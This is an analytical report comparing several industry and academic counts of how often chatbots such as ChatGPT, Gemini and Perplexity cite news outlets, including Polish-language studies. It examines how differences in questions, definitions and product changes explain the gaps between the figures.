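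Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported a similar pattern in October. Government health sites, research sites and regulators had climbed in the ranking of ChatGPT's US citations, and explainers had dropped. Most answers to logged-out users of the free version involved no web search, so those users would have seen few links.

The August change alone could account for Muck Rack's fall. If ChatGPT's journalism share in the example above drops from 30 to 12 percent, the 60 percent loss Searchable found for editorial pages, the total for the three chatbots falls from 27 to 22 percent without the Perplexity effect. Adding that effect would take the total below 19 percent. Muck Rack's figure is higher, so at least one of the two effects must be weaker than in these examples. Searchable's questions and definition of editorial pages also differ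 from Muck Rack's, and a 60 percent loss may be too high for journalism as a whole.

### Falls of up to 90 percent

On 16 November, the trade publication Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90 percent while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The article, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026), compares the drops to the broad revisions that Google makes to its ranking system several times a year. Google announces those revisions, but according to Crowe, the drops in ChatGPT came without an announcement.

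"Up to 90 percent" describes the worst case, not the average, and concerns only one chatbot. If ten publishers together received a fifth of ChatGPT's links to journalism, and each lost 90 percent of its links to pages that aren't journalism, Muck Rack's total in the example above would fall by about 1.4 points. That would be disastrous for the publishers, but it would explain less than a third of the fall from 27 to 22 percent.

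Publishers' Google rankings stayed stable, though they would probably have fallen if the articles had become worse or the websites had broken. The causes are therefore more likely to be on OpenAI's side, unless a publisher blocks OpenAI's search crawler, in which case it loses citations in ChatGPT but keeps its place on Google. Anyone can check for this, because the file in which a website lists the crawlers it blocks is public.

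*Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, by the newsletter author lilyraynyc, starts from the hypothesis that citation trends in most language models mirror Google's results. This seems to contradict Crowe's finding, but both could be right. A site that Google demotes may well lose citations in chatbots that rely on Google's results, and a site in good standing with Google can still lose them when OpenAI changes its own system.

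A handful of test questions may also not show a real fall in a publisher's citations, because the websites a chatbot cites vary between runs. When Muck Rack repeated a prompt on the same day, ChatGPT cited only 41 percent of the same websites again, compared with 45 percent for Gemini and 94 percent for Perplexity, according to Moraru. *AI Citations* (Southern, 2026) notes that most citations that disappear later come back. Searchable measured how much turnover was normal. Between two short periods before 8 August, only 43 percent of the five most cited brands stayed in the top five. Across the change, 31 percent did, so the change added only about 12 points to the normal turnover.

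### Wikipedia and YouTube in late 2025

A similar sudden shift had happened in the summer of 2025, when ChatGPT began to rely heavily on a few sites. According to an analysis quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic*, Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations rose 62 percent from its July low, to nearly 13 percent, and Reddit's share passed 10 percent.

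ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia then fell. Semrush, a company that sells search marketing software, tracked 230,000 prompts from 14 July to 12 October 2025, and Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT Cuts Ties With Reddit and Wikipedia* dates the drop to around 11 September. According to Semrush, the two were still ChatGPT's most cited sites. Sergei Rogulin, who heads Semrush's work on search visibility, can only guess at OpenAI's reasons as an outsider, but he believes the company wanted to avoid citing certain sites too often, partly to make ChatGPT harder to manipulate.

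Muck Rack blamed the same change for the fall in earned media from 89 to 82 percent in its December edition, according to MediaPost. That change can't explain why journalism's share also fell in that edition. If Wikipedia drops from 13 to 5 percent of ChatGPT's links and the other links stay as they were, every other site's share rises, and a journalism share of 27 percent becomes 29.5 percent. Something else must have lowered journalism's share, perhaps the addition of Perplexity or the increase in press releases.

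Gemini's burst of YouTube links in November 2025 had the opposite effect. If YouTube took a tenth of Gemini's links and every other site's share shrank proportionally, a journalism share of 27 percent would fall to about 24. The increase stopped abruptly after a few weeks, so it looks more like an experiment or a fault than favouritism by Google, which owns YouTube.

ChatGPT's mix of sources kept changing over the winter. *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tracked 2 million ChatGPT citations on a constant set of prompts. Listicles, which are list articles such as "the ten best laptops", fell from 17.8 percent of citations in November to 15.5 percent in January. Some of their share went to Reddit and to Wikipedia, whose own share had fallen only a few months earlier.

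### Telling the causes apart

Several kinds of product change can move journalism's share overnight, and they leave different traces in the data.

A chatbot can cite a website less because the site has dropped out of the search index or because the chatbot has lost access to it. The best example is Reddit in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations had fallen 86.4 percent, based on data from Promptwatch, another tracking company. Its co-founder Klaas Foppen said the obvious candidate was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but warned that "a data-collection issue cannot be ruled out". Searchable had better evidence on the cause. It found that ChatGPT's searches mentioned Reddit only 25 percent less often than before, while the number of Reddit pages ChatGPT read fell by 87 percent. Searchable concluded that ChatGPT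 had lost access to Reddit. The same pattern would appear if a filter removed Reddit from the search results before the model saw them. A general decision to trust forums less doesn't fit the data, because other sites with user posts held steady or gained.

When selection changes instead, the chatbot still finds the pages but cites them less. Editorial pages seem to have lost share at both stages in August. Their share of the pages consulted fell to 64 percent of its earlier level, and their share of citations fell to 40 percent of its earlier level. Since 0.40 is about 0.64 times 0.63, the two stages contributed about equally to the fall. The 64 percent figure depends on the panel that OpenAI may have changed, so this split is tentative.

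OpenAI or Google can also change how many links an answer shows. If an answer has ten links, three of them to newspapers, and the chatbot drops five of the other seven, journalism's share doubles from 30 to 60 percent although no newspaper has gained a link. Gemini's use of citations fell by 23 percentage points around March 2026, which Seer Interactive connects with a new, more visual layout for Gemini's answers. Readers can detect such a change only if a study publishes the number of links as well as the shares. The study also has to explain what it counts. Muck Rack found five links per ChatGPT answer in May, while SISTRIX, a search analytics company, found about 30 sources per answer in the same month. Searchable, which counted only links in the answer text, found fewer than one.

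New models have known release dates, so they are the easiest cause to test, but a drop that follows a release may have another cause. In *ChatGPT’s cited web sources fell about 20% after model transition*, Çıtak (2026) examined 27,000 answers and found that ChatGPT cited about 20 percent fewer websites after it moved to GPT-5.3 Instant in early March 2026. But Promptwatch saw citations decline across all the ChatGPT models it followed, which suggests that the shared search system had changed too. seoClarity, a search marketing company, recorded sharp drops on 8 March and 19 April, then a recovery in May towards the earlier level. That recovery would be hard to explain if the new model had lastingly given fewer links. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5 mini in SISTRIX's tests on 23 May, the number of sources per answer fell only from 30.9 to 28.4. Citations of Wikipedia and Reddit began rising in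 summer 2025, weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, so that model can't have started the rise.

The cleanest test would put the same questions every day to a fixed version of a model and to the current version, and record the pages each consults and cites. If the results change for both on the same day, the search system is the likely cause. If they change only for the current version, the likely cause is the model. A simpler comparison of journalism's share of citations in May and September, on the same questions and separately for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, would do much to explain the fall in Muck Rack's figure from 27 to 22 percent.

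## Meltwater and BuzzStream: how the definition of news changes the share

Muck Rack's journalism share changed by five percentage points within a few months, but counts by other companies differ by much more. Meltwater put news at 37.6 percent of citations in May 2026, while BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*, published in March, put it at 14 percent.

The choice of chatbots doesn't explain the gap. BuzzStream covered ChatGPT, Gemini, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Meltwater's *AI Search Visibility Report* (2026) gives April figures for the same four products, ranging from 34.1 percent for Gemini to 51.1 percent for ChatGPT, so no mix of them could produce a total below 34 percent. Weighting Meltwater's figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by the links each probably contributed to Muck Rack's May edition gives a news share of 42 percent, compared with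 Muck Rack's 27. Apart from a few months' difference in timing, the remaining explanations are the questions asked and what each company counts as news.

### Meltwater's monthly count

Meltwater's monthly figures come from GenAI Lens, its software for tracking how chatbots describe a brand. The count covers Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot as well as the four products above.

The monthly reports don't explain where the questions come from. Meltwater runs its GenAI Lens customers' prompts every 24 to 48 hours, and the citation count may come from those prompts or from a separate set written by Meltwater's staff. If it comes from customers' prompts, a few large new clients could change the news share even if the chatbots stayed the same. The number of citations grew from about 5.35 million in April to about 8 million in May, so the prompt set quite likely changed.

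| Month covered | Published | News | Social media | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 28 May | 38.3% | 5.6% | 53.2% |
| April 2026 | 28 May | 39.5% | 7.2% | 50.3% |
| May 2026 | 17 June | 37.6% | 5.8% | 53.7% |
| June 2026 | 3 July | 35.0% | 6.9% | 55.2% |

The figure in the last row comes from a graphic at the top of Meltwater's report headed June 2026. The report's text and tables repeat the May figures, and only the graphic has new ones, including 35.0 percent for news, "-2.6 pts". The May figure was 37.6 percent, so the new one must cover June. The text still describes news as staying in a stable band of roughly 37 to 40 percent, although the June figure is below it. Rzeczpospolita used the May figure on 24 August, seven weeks after the June figure came out.

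None of these reports covers August, when ChatGPT began to cite publishers much less, but that drop would have had little effect on Meltwater's overall news share. ChatGPT supplied 9,010 of the Wikipedia citations in May. In April, Wikipedia made up 3.7 percent of ChatGPT's citations. If that was still true in May, ChatGPT produced about 240,000 citations, or 3 percent of Meltwater's total. A 60 percent fall in ChatGPT's news share would then lower Meltwater's overall news share by about one percentage point.

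Meltwater calls its news category "Earned/News" and doesn't define it in the monthly reports. It has separate categories for social media, reviews, wikis and press releases, and "Other" covers corporate websites, blogs, documentation and small specialist sites. The best available clue to what "Earned/News" includes is a guide to Meltwater's older media monitoring product, which divides news into general news, trade publications, aggregators such as Yahoo News and MSN, stock market updates, press release wires and announcements of market research reports. The search code for "general news" also includes government sites, job portals and sites of unknown type. According to the guide, filtering out the less journalistic kinds removes more than half of the coverage for some companies.

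The chatbot count can't follow exactly the same rules, because it counts blogs and press releases in other categories. But if it uses even part of this scheme, its news category includes much more than newspapers and broadcasters.

Another Meltwater study, *How LinkedIn Content Wins in AI Search* (2026), shows how much the categories matter. Meltwater produced it with LinkedIn and analysed 9.5 million citations from six of the eight products, using business questions such as "How to shorten enterprise sales cycles?" The breakdown has no news category. It attributes 47.5 percent of citations to sites with user-generated content, such as LinkedIn, Reddit and YouTube, whereas the monthly count for April gives social media 7.2 percent.

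The 47.5 percent doesn't fit the rest of the LinkedIn study either. YouTube, the most cited site, has 1.52 percent of citations, LinkedIn 0.53 percent and Reddit 0.44 percent. The breakdown probably covers only a short list of sites Meltwater selected, since its company websites belong to just 69 vendors. News sites may be in the remaining 18.8 percent, or Meltwater may have left them out.

### BuzzStream's count

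BuzzStream sells software for pitching stories and links to journalists and other websites. For its study it worked with Citation Labs, a link-building company whose tracking tool, XOFU, supplied the data. They put 3,600 questions about ten industries to the four products for a week starting 27 January 2026 and collected about 4 million citations. BuzzStream published the full list of questions.

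Some of the questions ask for general information, some compare two companies ("Is Sony better than Bose?") and some ask what a company is or does ("What is Chase known for?"). News made up about 18 percent of citations for the comparisons and 7.26 percent for the questions about a single company. The lower figure makes sense because a chatbot can find what a bank is known for on the bank's own website. According to BuzzStream's *50 AI Statistics Digital PR and SEO Should Know* (2026), companies' "About" and product pages supplied 35 percent of the citations for such questions.

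The news share also depends on which industries are included. Energy accounted for 31 percent of all news citations. If each of the ten industries produced a tenth of the total citations, leaving out energy would lower the news share from 14 to about 11 percent.

The result also mostly reflects Google's products. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a follow-up using the same data, found that publishers that had a data deal with the chatbot's owner received 28.5 percent of ChatGPT's news citations, 0.77 percent of those from the three Google products and 2.94 percent overall. For these percentages to be consistent, ChatGPT must have supplied only about 8 percent of the news citations.

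BuzzStream gives no rule for what counts as a news publication. Its ten most cited news publications include Reuters, CNBC and Bloomberg, but also Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment commentary, the Nasdaq stock exchange's website, and Recharge, a trade paper for the renewable energy industry. So its definition isn't especially strict, even though it reports the lowest news share of the three companies.

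BuzzStream classed 81 percent of the news citations as news and editorial content and the rest as affiliate content, meaning the kind of reviews and product lists that earn publishers a commission on sales. For the company comparisons, the affiliate share rose to 39 percent. In a separate breakdown, 6.2 percent of news citations went to syndicated stories, which one outlet republishes from another, and 0.32 percent to press releases on sites such as Yahoo and MSN.

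To find syndicated stories, BuzzStream looked at known syndication networks and flagged pages whose author didn't match the publication, then checked those by hand. It says the method isn't foolproof, because some sites repost press releases without labelling them. It also concludes that chatbots don't seem to prioritise Yahoo and MSN, yet Yahoo is the most cited news site in the study, with 30,464 citations, or 5.4 percent of all news citations. Either Yahoo accounts for most of the 6.2 percent counted as syndicated, or BuzzStream treated many Yahoo pages as original.

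Local news sites, including local radio stations, received roughly 1,000 of the 4 million total citations, or 0.18 percent of news citations. BuzzStream points out that its questions, such as how Nike compares with Adidas, had no real local angle, and that it would expect many more local citations if they had. The figure is therefore little evidence of how chatbots answer questions about a town council or a school closure.

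### Five borderline pages

The table shows where five kinds of page would probably fall. Meltwater's column relies partly on its media monitoring guide, which may not apply to the chatbot count.

| Page | Meltwater | BuzzStream |
|---|---|---|
| Product review on a newspaper's site | Unsettled: news or reviews | News (affiliate content) |
| Trade magazine article | Probably news | News, at least for larger trade titles |
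| Syndicated story on Yahoo | Probably news | News (syndicated) |
| Press release reposted by a news site | Unsettled: press release or news | News (syndicated press release, if labelled) |
| Personal finance comparison page | Unsettled: news, reviews or other | Unsettled: news or blog |

Much of the uncertainty about Meltwater's figure comes from not knowing whether the company classifies pages or whole websites. Its media monitoring product classifies individual articles, so an unedited press release on a television station's site counts as a press release. But in the July report, Meltwater calls the 37.6 percent a share of "citation domain count", which suggests that it classified whole websites when it counted chatbot citations. If so, a press release reposted on a news site counts as news, and so does a newspaper's review of vacuum cleaners.

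Reviews can make up a large part of a newspaper's citations. *Buying Guides and AI Visibility* (Torossian, 2026) covers the 50 most cited media pages in each of five industries, including beauty and financial services. Buying guides, reviews and comparisons received 63 percent of the 39,739 citations to those pages. In financial services, all 18 Wall Street Journal pages on the list came from Buy Side, the paper's shopping section, which launched in 2022 with a staff separate from the newsroom. Those 18 pages received at least 72.6 percent of the Journal's citations in that industry.

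Torossian founded 5W, the public relations agency that did the study, and advises brands to seek coverage in such guides. His figures cover only the most cited pages, in industries where people shop around, so they don't contradict BuzzStream's finding that 81 percent of news citations went to editorial content. But they show that a chatbot citing the Wall Street Journal may not be citing its reporting.

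Comparison pages are the hardest to classify. NerdWallet, which compares credit cards and loans, was the tenth most cited site in Meltwater's May data, with 40,752 citations, but Meltwater doesn't give its category. NerdWallet isn't among BuzzStream's ten most cited news sites, even though BuzzStream's questions included Chase and other financial companies. BuzzStream may well have classed it as a blog. Muck Rack treats a similar site, Bankrate, as a media outlet.

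Moving NerdWallet in or out of the news category would change Meltwater's total by only half a point, but treating thousands of similar sites the same way could change it a great deal. In BuzzStream's data, "blog/content" makes up 53.46 percent of all citations, and BuzzStream describes about half of that (27 percent of all citations) as comparisons or market analysis. Counting those pages as news would raise BuzzStream's news share from 14 to 41 percent, above Meltwater's figure for May.

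Many of those pages must be companies' own blog posts, which Meltwater puts under "Other", so the definition probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Differences in the questions asked could explain much of the rest, since Muck Rack's journalism share ranged from 18 to 46 percent depending on the type of question. By contrast, a stricter definition that excluded affiliate content would lower BuzzStream's figure only a little, to 11.4 percent.

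### What the companies sell

Meltwater has 27,000 customers, many of them public relations and marketing teams. Its chief product officer, Chris Hackney, argues that organisations that appear in reputable earned media are among those that will show up when buyers make decisions. A high news share supports that argument, and frequent changes are a reason to pay for monthly tracking.

At least one of the changes is mostly due to rounding. Meltwater reports that the share of press releases halved in May, from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. By its own counts, the share fell by about a fifth, from 0.35 percent in April (18,800 of 5.35 million) to 0.28 percent in May (22,679 of 8 million), even though the number of press release citations rose.

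BuzzStream has a similar interest in a high news share, because many of its customers pitch to news outlets. But it found that blogs received almost four times as many citations as news publications, which makes the 14 percent more believable. Its partner, Citation Labs, had less interest in a high news share, since a link-building company can do good business with blogs. In BuzzStream's *How AI Mentions and Cites Your Brand*, Citation Labs' founder, Garrett French, says that 80 percent of the study's citations went to other people's websites. Muck Rack's 84 percent for earned media is close to this, but its journalism share is about twice BuzzStream's.

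The low figures for press releases suit all three companies, because wire services compete with media pitching for the same budgets. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* takes BuzzStream's data as a sign that AI search favours original reporting. The data are convincing for wire copies, because BuzzStream found that newswires received 0.21 percent of all citations, even though Meltwater says a single release usually produces 100 to 150 copies online.

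In BuzzStream's data, 18 percent of ChatGPT's citations were to newsrooms on companies' own websites and the press releases in them. When asked what Target sells, for example, ChatGPT cited a 2015 press release from the retailer's site about the sale of its pharmacies to CVS.

The news share in Meltwater's count fell from 39.5 percent in April to 35.0 percent in June. A fall goes against the company's interest, so there is little reason to suspect that Meltwater exaggerated it. It is harder to tell whether the chatbots or the questions changed. Anyone can ask the same products BuzzStream's questions again and sort the links under a different definition of news, but outsiders can't do this with Meltwater's count because the company publishes neither its questions nor the list of sites it counts as news.

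## Two counts of chatbot answers in Poland

The questions that Muck Rack and BuzzStream have published are in English, but two other companies have counted citations in chatbot answers for Polish users. Rankfor.ai studied answers about companies and reports the press's share of citations. Rzeczpospolita printed its results alongside the 27 percent figure. The Polish agency Semgence studied answers about products and services, and mainly reports the number of links and the visits they bring.

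### Rankfor.ai's analysis

Rankfor.ai analysed more than 119,000 citations that Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok gave in August 2026. Of these, 44.7 percent were to company websites and nearly 21 percent were to editorial articles.

Rankfor.ai doesn't appear to have published the August analysis. Rzeczpospolita's article doesn't give the questions, the number of companies, the rule for what counts as an editorial article, or how many citations came from each chatbot and each language. With 119,000 citations, chance should have little effect on the overall shares, but nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

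*Who Gets Named* (2026), a paper by Rankfor.ai's chief executive, Dmitrij Żatuchin, gives some idea of how the company works. On 24 July, Żatuchin put 120 questions about estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers to models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Software sent each question five times through the companies' programming interfaces. The first 600 calls to OpenAI went to an interface that couldn't search the web for that model, so Żatuchin had to repeat them. Even then, 23 percent of OpenAI's responses had no citations. If Rankfor.ai used the same method in August, its figure for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's programming interface, whose answers may differ from the app's.

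The August figure of 44.7 percent for "company websites" probably also includes competitors, shops and agencies. *How Large Language Models Source Brand Reputation Across Languages and Markets* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that only 14.3 percent of citations led to the website of the brand in question. In *Who Gets Named*, pages owned by any firm made up 44 to 45 percent, almost exactly the August figure. Duszczyk treats the figure as companies praising themselves, but competitors have no reason to flatter the company the user asked about.

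The article is also inconsistent about what its percentages measure, and not only when it compares Gemini with ChatGPT.

| Figure | Described as a share of |
|---|---|
| Company sites 44.7%, editorial articles 21% | citations |
| Press 42% on critical subjects | "information" |
| Media 21–29% in Polish, 18% in English | the content of answers, or possibly answers |
| Gemini over 21%, ChatGPT 11% | answers |
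| Media 26% when the user wants a recommendation | not stated |

All of these figures are probably shares of links, not answers. Suppose instead that Gemini cited the press in 21 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 11 percent, and that a third of the links in those answers led to the press. The press would then have about 7 percent of Gemini's links and 4 percent of ChatGPT's. If the three chatbots gave equal numbers of links, Grok's press share would have to be above 50 percent to bring the total to 21. If the figures are shares of links, Grok's share would have to be only about 30 percent. That is still high, and part of it could come from pages that Grok found but didn't cite, since xAI's list of sources can include those.

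The gap between Gemini and ChatGPT may be recent. Rzeczpospolita published the results on 24 August. By Searchable's count, editorial pages had lost 60 percent of their share of ChatGPT's citations on 8 August. A drop of that size would cut a press share of 27 percent to 11 percent. If the change also affected the version that Rankfor.ai tested, then a month earlier ChatGPT may have cited the press at least as often as Gemini did.

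Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the publisher. In Żatuchin's audit of brand sources, the automatic labels suggested that Gemini never cited a brand's own website, but the real figure was 5.8 percent once he recovered the publishers from the titles attached to the links. The August comparison with ChatGPT would mean very little without the same step.

The higher share for recommendations is easier to believe because BuzzStream found a larger difference in the same direction. Its questions comparing two companies drew far more news citations than those about a single company, such as "Why is Delta important in travel?" (quoted by the trade publication Digiday).

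Żatuchin says Rzeczpospolita's website appears in citations for two thirds of the brands, but a site can reach that share with a very small fraction of all citations. If the study covered 100 brands, each had about 1,190 citations on average. A website that received one in every thousand citations, spread at random, would appear at least once for about 70 of the 100 brands.

### Answers to critical questions

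Duszczyk bases his case that chatbots need journalism mainly on the press's 42 percent share of sources on faults, controversies and management mistakes. He adds that nearly 40 percent of this press material came from national newspapers. If that is a share of the 42 percent, national papers supplied about 17 percent of the sources on these subjects.

Most of the rise from 21 to 42 percent would happen even if chatbots had no special preference for newspapers on awkward subjects. Company websites rarely discuss their owners' failings, so they are of little use in these answers. If they all drop out and the other sources keep their relative proportions, the press share becomes 21 ÷ (100 − 44.7), or 38 percent, which leaves only four points to explain. Sources other than companies and newspapers would also gain, from 34 percent of citations to as much as 58 percent.

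It's also unclear whether Rankfor.ai asked critical questions. Duszczyk introduces the 42 percent as a result of sentiment analysis, which sorts text by its tone. Rankfor.ai may have asked ordinary questions, picked out the negative answers afterwards and counted their sources. In *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin (2026) scored the tone of whole answers with a program that, he warns, rates long, list-like answers as more negative than a person would. Under that method, a newspaper article about a new factory counts as a source of criticism if it appears in an answer the program rates as negative.

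A direct test would ask a chatbot the same critical questions twice, once with press websites blocked from its search, and compare how much accurate criticism each set of answers contained.

### Polish and English answers

According to Żatuchin, chatbots draw 21 to 29 percent of their answers about brands from media when the question is in Polish, compared with about 18 percent in English. The article doesn't specify whether the range reflects differences between chatbots, industries or types of question, so the gap could be from 3 to 11 percentage points. He adds that the titles cited differ between the two languages much more than the number of citations does.

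Duszczyk cites unnamed experts who argue that chatbots have fewer specialised forums and databases to draw on in smaller languages, so they rely more on the press.

Żatuchin's own data offer little support for this idea. His audit of brand sources includes 35,880 citations from answers about 46 Polish brands. YouTube was the most cited site, with 6.4 percent of citations, ahead of the price comparison site Ceneo and the marketplace Allegro. Four job and careers sites together received 637 citations, about twice as many as Polish Wikipedia. The Polish web doesn't seem short of specialised sites. Żatuchin did see possible signs of a thinner web in Estonian, Finnish, Latvian and Lithuanian, but he suggested that chatbots there fall back on Wikipedia and the brand's own website, not newspapers.

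In *The Language Blind Spot*, he put the same questions about 66 brands to three chatbots in twelve languages, and the English answers were the most negative. He suggested a possible reason that is close to the reverse of the experts' explanation. Languages with plenty of news coverage may bring more critical journalism into the answers, while thin coverage in smaller languages may leave neutral or promotional material. He couldn't test this because he had no measure of how much coverage each language has.

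The twelve-language data can't show whether the press share varies by language, because the categories were too crude. The mix of source types barely differed between languages (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.036). But 77 percent of the citations went into a catch-all category that included trade press and local news, which could easily hide a large difference in the use of newspapers. Only 0.7 percent counted as leading news outlets. Two or three months later, Rankfor.ai put editorial articles at 21 percent, so it must have changed its definition.

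The results are mixed even in the small category for leading news outlets. The category's share was 1.2 percent in Latvian and Lithuanian, 0.9 percent in Estonian and Finnish, 0.6 percent in the Germanic languages, including English, and 0.3 percent in Polish, Czech and Slovak. The Baltic figures fit the idea that the press fills gaps in small languages, but if that idea were right, the Slavic figure should be higher than the Germanic one.

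A high press share isn't limited to small languages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) puts news media at 28.8 percent of about 159,000 citations, near the top of Rankfor.ai's range for Polish. This doesn't refute the explanation, because China has different chatbots and a different web.

Other explanations fit the Polish figures at least as well. Polish newspapers write far more about Polish companies than English-language newspapers do, so a search in Polish may find more articles. The language of the question also changes which companies appear in the answer. When Żatuchin switched from English to a brand's home language, the share of answers that named the brand rose by 80 percentage points for local companies and by 15 for multinationals. An English answer may therefore discuss different companies and cite different sources.

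The questions may have differed too. In *Who Gets Named*, only nine of the English questions had an exact translation, and some of the others were written for foreigners moving to Poland. If the Polish questions in August more often asked for recommendations, that alone would raise the press share.

The mix of chatbots could also make the press's share of links differ between languages. For example, the press might make up 21 percent of Gemini's links and 11 percent of ChatGPT's in both languages. The combined share would then be 16 percent in English if each chatbot supplied half of the links, and 20 percent in Polish if Gemini supplied 90 percent of them. The share of answers without links varied by market in July, from 2 percent in Lithuania and Estonia to 19 percent in Ireland, where all the questions were in English. In Poland it was 9 percent. The use of forums also depends on the chatbot.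 Semrush's *AI citations to social media & UGC* reports that citations of social media and other user-written content grew 52 percent on Google's AI products and fell 44 percent on ChatGPT.

To decide between these explanations, a study would need to use exactly the same questions about the same companies in both languages and report each chatbot separately. It should also run for more than a day or two, since *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 2026) found that half of chatbots' citations disappear the next day, though most come back. Most importantly, it should publish both the share and the number of links of each type per answer. Suppose English answers contain 18 press links and 82 others, and the press share in Polish is 25 percent. If Polish lacks forums and databases, the Polish answers should still contain 18 press links but only 54 others. If Polish newspapers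 cover these companies more, the Polish answers should still contain 82 other links but about 27 press links.

Żatuchin has put the citations from his twelve-language study online for anyone to use, with the website for each. Someone could sort those websites into newspapers, forums and databases to check whether chatbots cite newspapers more where they cite forums and databases less.

### Semgence's count of links and visits

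Paweł Gontarek of Semgence collected 1.43 million citations from 194,000 answers by seven AI products. iMagazine's *Perplexity cytuje najwięcej, ChatGPT najmniej. Wielki paradoks ruchu z asystentów AI* (2026) gives the results by product. The last column shows the share of links that go to addresses ending in .pl, Poland's national domain.

| Product | Links per answer | Share of .pl links |
|---|---|---|
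| Perplexity | 16.0 | 69.7% |
| Gemini | 10.6 | 71.1% |
| AI Overviews | 8.9 | 74.2% |
| Copilot | 4.6 | 79.5% |
| Claude | 3.5 | 65.8% |
| ChatGPT | 1.5 | 46.8% |
| AI Mode | not given | 69.3% |

iMagazine gives no figure for news media. The only type of site with a percentage is price comparison sites and marketplaces, which received 10.6 percent of the links in AI Overviews. The .pl share can't stand in for journalism, because Allegro and Ceneo have .pl addresses just as Rzeczpospolita does. It isn't a reliable measure of Polish sources either. Gontarek points out that many Polish shops and services use .com or .eu, and the Polish edition of the job site Indeed, one of the four careers sites in Żatuchin's data, has a .com address.

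ChatGPT averaged 1.5 links per answer, far fewer than the five Muck Rack found in May. Muck Rack's average may leave out answers without links, while Semgence's seems to include them. If ChatGPT still gives five links whenever it cites anything, an average of 1.5 means 30 percent of its answers have links. Changes to ChatGPT's search during the year could also explain some of the difference.

Yet Gontarek found that ChatGPT accounted for 93 percent of the measurable visits from AI assistants in Google Analytics data from 25 companies.

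Semgence's averages count the links in a single answer. The number of visits equals the number of answers people read, multiplied by the links per answer and the chance that a reader clicks a given link. Even if Perplexity sent all of the remaining 7 percent, ChatGPT would be sending 13 times as many visitors with less than a tenth as many links per answer. To do that, ChatGPT would have to give about 140 times as many answers as Perplexity if readers were equally likely to click any link, but only 13 times as many if they clicked equally often per answer, regardless of how many links it had.

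The smaller number is probably closer to the truth. Someone who sees sixteen links is unlikely to open ten times as many pages as someone who sees one or two, and iMagazine suggests that readers often treat a long list of sources only as reassurance. ChatGPT has a large lead in use. *Z LLM-ów w Polsce korzysta już 13 mln użytkowników. ChatGPT na czele* reports that 13 million people in Poland used chatbots in March 2026, with ChatGPT in first place. The title of WirtualneMedia.pl's *ChatGPT i długo nic. Claude wyprzedził w Polsce Perplexity* (2026) means "ChatGPT, then nothing for a long way. Claude has overtaken Perplexity in Poland".

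The 93 percent leaves out most visits from Google's AI search, because Google Analytics usually records a click in AI Overviews or AI Mode as an ordinary visit from Google search. The omission could be large, since Google had 89 percent of the Polish search market in June 2026, according to KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Walka o widoczność w sieci*. The 93 percent also describes visits to 25 companies' websites, and newspapers may get a different mix of visits.

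Semgence's results undermine Duszczyk's conclusion from the Rankfor.ai data that press coverage is worth twice as much to a company in Google's products as in ChatGPT. Combining the two studies gives about two press links in each Gemini answer (10.6 × 0.21) and one in every six ChatGPT answers (1.5 × 0.11). Gemini thus gives about thirteen times as many press links per answer, but far more people read ChatGPT's answers. If Polish users read 90 answers from ChatGPT for every 10 from Gemini, they would see about 15 press links from ChatGPT and 22 from Gemini. The press would then make up 15 percent of all the links they saw, well below the 21 percent in Rankfor.ai's count.

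## What chatbots cite when real users ask the questions

Muck Rack, BuzzStream and Rankfor.ai all chose the questions they put to chatbots. The main academic count, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), uses questions that members of the public typed themselves. It found that 32,865 of 366,087 citations, or 9.0 percent, led to news outlets, a third of Muck Rack's 27 percent.

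### How Yang counted news links

The questions come from Search Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models that can search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran it from 18 March to 8 May 2025 and describe it in *Search Arena* (2025). A visitor asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the better one. The published data contain 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries, and about half of the conversations include a vote.

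Yang extracted the links from the answers of 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and reduced each link to its domain, such as nytimes.com. Yang then checked the 83,533 domains against a list of news sites and found 1,795 matches. The list combines the catalogues of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate news outlets, with two other directories and several academic datasets.

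The definition of news doesn't seem very strict. It includes Forbes, Healthline, The Motley Fool and BioMed Central, which publishes scientific journals. Newspapers' product reviews also count, because Yang classified whole domains. But a list of domains can also miss small outlets and trade titles, and 60.1 percent of the citations went to domains that Yang left unclassified. If a tenth of those citations were to news, the news share would be 15 percent.

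The share of answers that cited news was higher than the share of links that went to news. Yang's statistical analysis covers 9,098 answers to English questions, each citing at least one news outlet. English made up 58 percent of the prompts, so roughly a quarter of the English answers must have cited news.

### Differences between providers

Adding up Yang's figures for the individual models gives the following totals.

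| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22,476 | 14,464 | 27,588 |
| Links per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Share of all links in the study | 11% | 19% | 70% |
| News share of links | 19.1% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| News links per answer | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

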